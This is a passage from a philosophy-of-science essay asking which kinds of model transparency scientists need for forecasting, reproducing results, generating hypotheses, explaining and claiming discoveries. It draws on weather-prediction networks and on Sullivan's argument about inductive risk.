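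Physicists may be able to gain partial knowledge of the rule. Creel mentions physicists who used visualisation to describe what an event-sorting network responds to. Gambhir and colleagues note that physicists often "distil" complicated networks into simpler, faster models for event selection. Physicists would still have to check which events the simpler model discards, since it can differ from the network it imitates.

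### Reproducing a result

Reproducing a computation requires the same code, settings and data, so it mainly needs run transparency and access to the code. Chalumeau and colleagues, for example, identify the exact revision of one network's weights and the source of each model's starting conditions. They also report using 49 versions of each forecast in 2025, instead of 50, because some files were missing from the archives.

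Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that hardware can also distort tests of the butterfly effect. A computer that stores about seven significant figures records a temperature of 300.00001 as 300. A disturbance that small would disappear before the forecast began, and the network would seem more stable than it was.

Gambhir and colleagues say that interpretability is paramount for reproducible work, whether or not the work is scientifically correct. Creel's scheme gives a more precise answer, that reproducing a forecast does not require functional transparency. A laboratory with the weights, code and data can obtain the same forecast without knowing what algorithm the network learned. The disagreement is partly about the word "interpretability", because Gambhir and colleagues count published code and documentation towards it.

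Structural transparency becomes important when a second team writes its own program and gets a different answer. Creel describes how a ready-made Python function for calculating integrals may accept a type of data and return a number without doing the calculation the programmer expected. Programmers wouldn't discover this by tracing their own code, because they misunderstood code that someone else wrote.

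A successful reproduction is also not evidence that the model is right about the world, because a second laboratory that used the same biased data would reproduce the bias.

### Generating hypotheses

For generating hypotheses, it is often enough to know how a model's output changes with its input. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used this knowledge to create storms that could happen but haven't. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and a weather model whose derivatives a computer can calculate. They used gradient descent to make small changes to the starting conditions that would steer the storm towards a chosen outcome. The altered Fiona followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the American coast in 2012. Its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. The same method worked for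 four other Atlantic hurricanes.

An emergency planner could use such a storm to assess whether a city's defences would be adequate. A meteorologist could compare the original and altered starting conditions for hints about what makes a storm turn west. Neither needs to understand the model's code. But a search for extreme results may find conditions under which the model is wrong, so both would want to run the altered conditions through a different model before relying on the result.

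### Explaining why a storm forms

FGN's success in tracking storms gives little help to a meteorologist who wants to know why they form. Chalumeau and colleagues acknowledge that forecast skill doesn't identify the physical mechanisms a model has learned. They also tested whether FGN's forecasts reproduced a physical relationship, that cyclones with lower central pressure generally have stronger winds. The rank correlation between pressure and wind speed was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. FGN's training scored each variable at each location separately, so it didn't directly reward getting this relationship right.

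That is a good sign for a forecaster, because it suggests that FGN's storms are consistently too weak rather than jumbled. But the meteorologist already knew the relationship, and a network could learn it from past storms without representing why low pressure produces strong winds.

A meteorologist can learn more by experimenting on a model. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) put Pangu-Weather into situations unlike its training data. They started from average conditions and added a steady source of heat in the tropics. The network produced the winds that theory predicts near the heat, as well as large waves that spread towards the poles. In another experiment, a localised disturbance added to the starting conditions could develop into a realistic hurricane. They conclude that the network encodes realistic physics in these experiments,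 and suggest using it to try out ideas before running a computationally demanding simulation.

Tests like these provide evidence about causes that ordinary forecasts don't, because the researchers choose what to change. A meteorologist could remove a patch of moist air and see whether the storm still forms. But Hakim and Masanam could judge the network's responses only because they already knew from theory what to expect. If removing the moist air had a surprising effect, researchers would need observations or a detailed simulation to determine whether real storms behave that way or only Pangu-Weather does.

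Hassanzadeh and colleagues give a reason for caution. They trained one network to predict the weather a day later and an otherwise identical one to predict the weather a day earlier. The first was skilful up to 9.1 days ahead and the second up to 6.5 days back. Physics-based equations can't predict earlier weather this way, because friction and mixing erase differences between atmospheric states. A program that runs the equations backwards magnifies the smallest errors until the calculation fails.

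The researchers trace both this and the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out fast, small-scale processes. Shortening the time between training examples made Pangu-Weather behave more like a physics-based model but forecast less accurately. The 24-hour version was skilful for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour version for only 2.0. Some of that loss may come from errors that accumulate at each step, because a ten-day forecast takes 240 steps with the 1-hour version and ten with the 24-hour version. But the researchers found a similar trade-off in a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables behaved much the same even with very short steps, whereas one trained on all the variables behaved like the true system but forecast the slow variables about seven times worse.

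A forecaster should therefore prefer the 24-hour version. A meteorologist studying how small disturbances grow has more reason to look at the 1-hour version, although it produces unrealistic variation at the smallest scales. If a storm starts with processes inside individual clouds, even complete functional transparency about either version might not reveal them, because the training data don't contain them. Studying those processes would require observations of clouds.

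### Claiming a discovery

Gambhir and colleagues hold that a genuine discovery must be both highly interpretable and highly explainable. They imagine a program that searches for a formula for gravitational energy and returns

*V*(*r*) = −*GMm*/*r* + α/*r*³

A physicist who knows only Newton's theory would expect the first term but not the second. The extra term might come from a poor way of scoring simple formulas, give a reason to distrust the model, or show that Newton's theory is incomplete. To choose between these explanations, the physicist would need to know that the formula describes what the model does, that no bug produced the extra term, and that the data were sound. All three of Creel's transparencies would help. But the physicist would still need evidence from elsewhere to settle the question, such as the slow drift of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain.

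The requirement seems right when the model's output is the evidence, but too strong for the use that Duede defends, in which a model only suggests an idea. For example, mathematicians fully understand the theorem about knots, but not the network that led to it. Only the claim has to be interpretable and explainable, and Creel's view allows the network to stay mostly opaque. Gambhir and colleagues make a related distinction between learning physics *with* machine learning, which they think has clearly happened, and learning it *from* machine learning. They answer "not yet" to the question of whether explainable AI has explained anything new in particle physics.

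| Aim | Most useful transparency | Mostly idle | Evidence needed from outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Run; functional for unprecedented cases | Structural | A record of predictions and outcomes |
| Replacing a simulation | Run, to know which conditions the training covered | Functional and structural | Comparison with the simulation on the quantity of interest |
| Detecting errors | Whichever covers the place where the error is | None in advance | Independent results, or knowledge of what the output should be |
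| Reproducing a result | Run and structural | Functional | None to repeat the computation; new data to test the finding |
| Generating hypotheses | Partial functional | Structural | An independent test of the hypothesis |
| Explaining | Functional; structural if the claim is about matching parts | Hardware details, once the run is sound | Evidence that the phenomenon works the same way |
| Claiming a discovery from the model's output | All three | None | Confirmation that doesn't depend on the model |

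### The cost of being wrong

Two scientists with the same aim may still need different amounts of transparency. Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that the more harm a false conclusion would do, the more evidence scientists need linking the model to the phenomenon, and the surer they need to be that they have described the model's own inferences correctly. For the second, they mainly need functional transparency.

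Sullivan's argument builds on an older idea about inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. A simple calculation illustrates it. Suppose accepting a true claim brings a benefit *B*, accepting a false one does harm *C*, and rejecting the claim does neither. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, accepting it is worthwhile on average when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

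If the harm equals the benefit, *p* has to exceed 0.5. If the harm is 19 times as large, *p* has to exceed 0.95.

Suppose the case for a claim requires both that a saliency map correctly shows which feature a network relies on and that this feature matters in the world. The probability that both are true can't be higher than the probability of either one. If the whole case must reach a probability of 0.95, each part must reach at least 0.95 too, so better evidence about the world can't make up for an unreliable saliency map.

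Sullivan applies this to the network that predicted sexual orientation from photographs. People have used theories that character shows in the face to justify racism and eugenics, so she thinks scientists need unusually strong evidence before accepting another theory of this kind. They also need a more detailed account of what the network responds to than they would need for a network that classifies handwritten digits. They should use a more reliable method of interpreting the network even if it takes much more computing power.

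The first demand can apply to the data before anyone trains a model. In a study of racial bias in American police stops, the records gave each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers suggested that drivers' own reports, or a third person's judgement from a licence photograph, might contain fewer errors. If faulty records hid a real bias, the study could discourage a needed reform.

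Sullivan's claim is about explanation and understanding. She leaves open whether high stakes always require transparency when people merely use a model. A hospital might be right to use an opaque but very reliable test for a deadly disease, since refusing to use it could also lead to deaths.

Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, goes further and suggests that the stakes affect whether someone counts as understanding at all. In the paper's example, Zoe and Thijs both use a website that recommends flats because "users like you" chose them. Zoe needs a home urgently and knows that such systems can discriminate by nationality or race, while Thijs is in no hurry and has never heard of the problem. Sullivan thinks Zoe has to know more about the system to understand her recommendations than Thijs does to understand his.

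The example doesn't isolate the effect of the stakes, because Zoe and Thijs are also asking different questions. Zoe wants to know whether the system is hiding some flats from her because of where she comes from. If Thijs asked the same question, he would need the same information, however little depended on the answer. The stakes make it more important for Zoe to find out, and they may determine how sure she should be, but they don't change which explanation is correct.

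### Is transparency just a matter of taste?

The need for transparency may look like a matter of taste if it depends on what scientists want and how much they worry about mistakes. Gambhir and colleagues seem to suggest this when they call the need for interpretability and explainability "highly problem dependent and subjective".

Scientists choose their aims, and no table can prove that explaining storms is more worthwhile than forecasting them. But they can be wrong about what a chosen aim requires. For example, someone who wants to reproduce a forecast but throws away the starting conditions has made a mistake. Sullivan makes the same point about explanations in discussing online shops. A false explanation of a shop's recommendations may work perfectly if its only purpose is to increase sales, but it fails if the purpose is to help customers understand the recommendations, even if every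 customer likes it.

How much an error matters isn't simply up to the scientist either. A false theory about sexual orientation could harm people whether or not the scientist cares. People can reasonably disagree about how to weigh such harms, but they can support their views with reasons and evidence, which they rarely do with tastes.

Gambhir and colleagues also suggest deciding, before interpreting a model, what to do with each possible result. A team that ranks a model's inputs should say in advance which ranking would make it reject the model, which would lead to further tests, and which would count as a possible discovery. Otherwise the team can explain away whatever it finds. If no result would change what the team does next, Gambhir and colleagues would question whether it needs the ranking. People can therefore check, at least partly, whether they need transparency by asking which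 decision it could change.

Deciding what counts as an error still takes some judgement. Google's researchers treated the arms in their network's images of dumbbells as a fault. Creel points out that this was a choice, because dumbbells exist for people to lift. The choice is easier with an aim in mind. An arm is a useful clue for a program that sorts photographs of people exercising, but a robot that relied on arms might fail to find a dumbbell on a rack.
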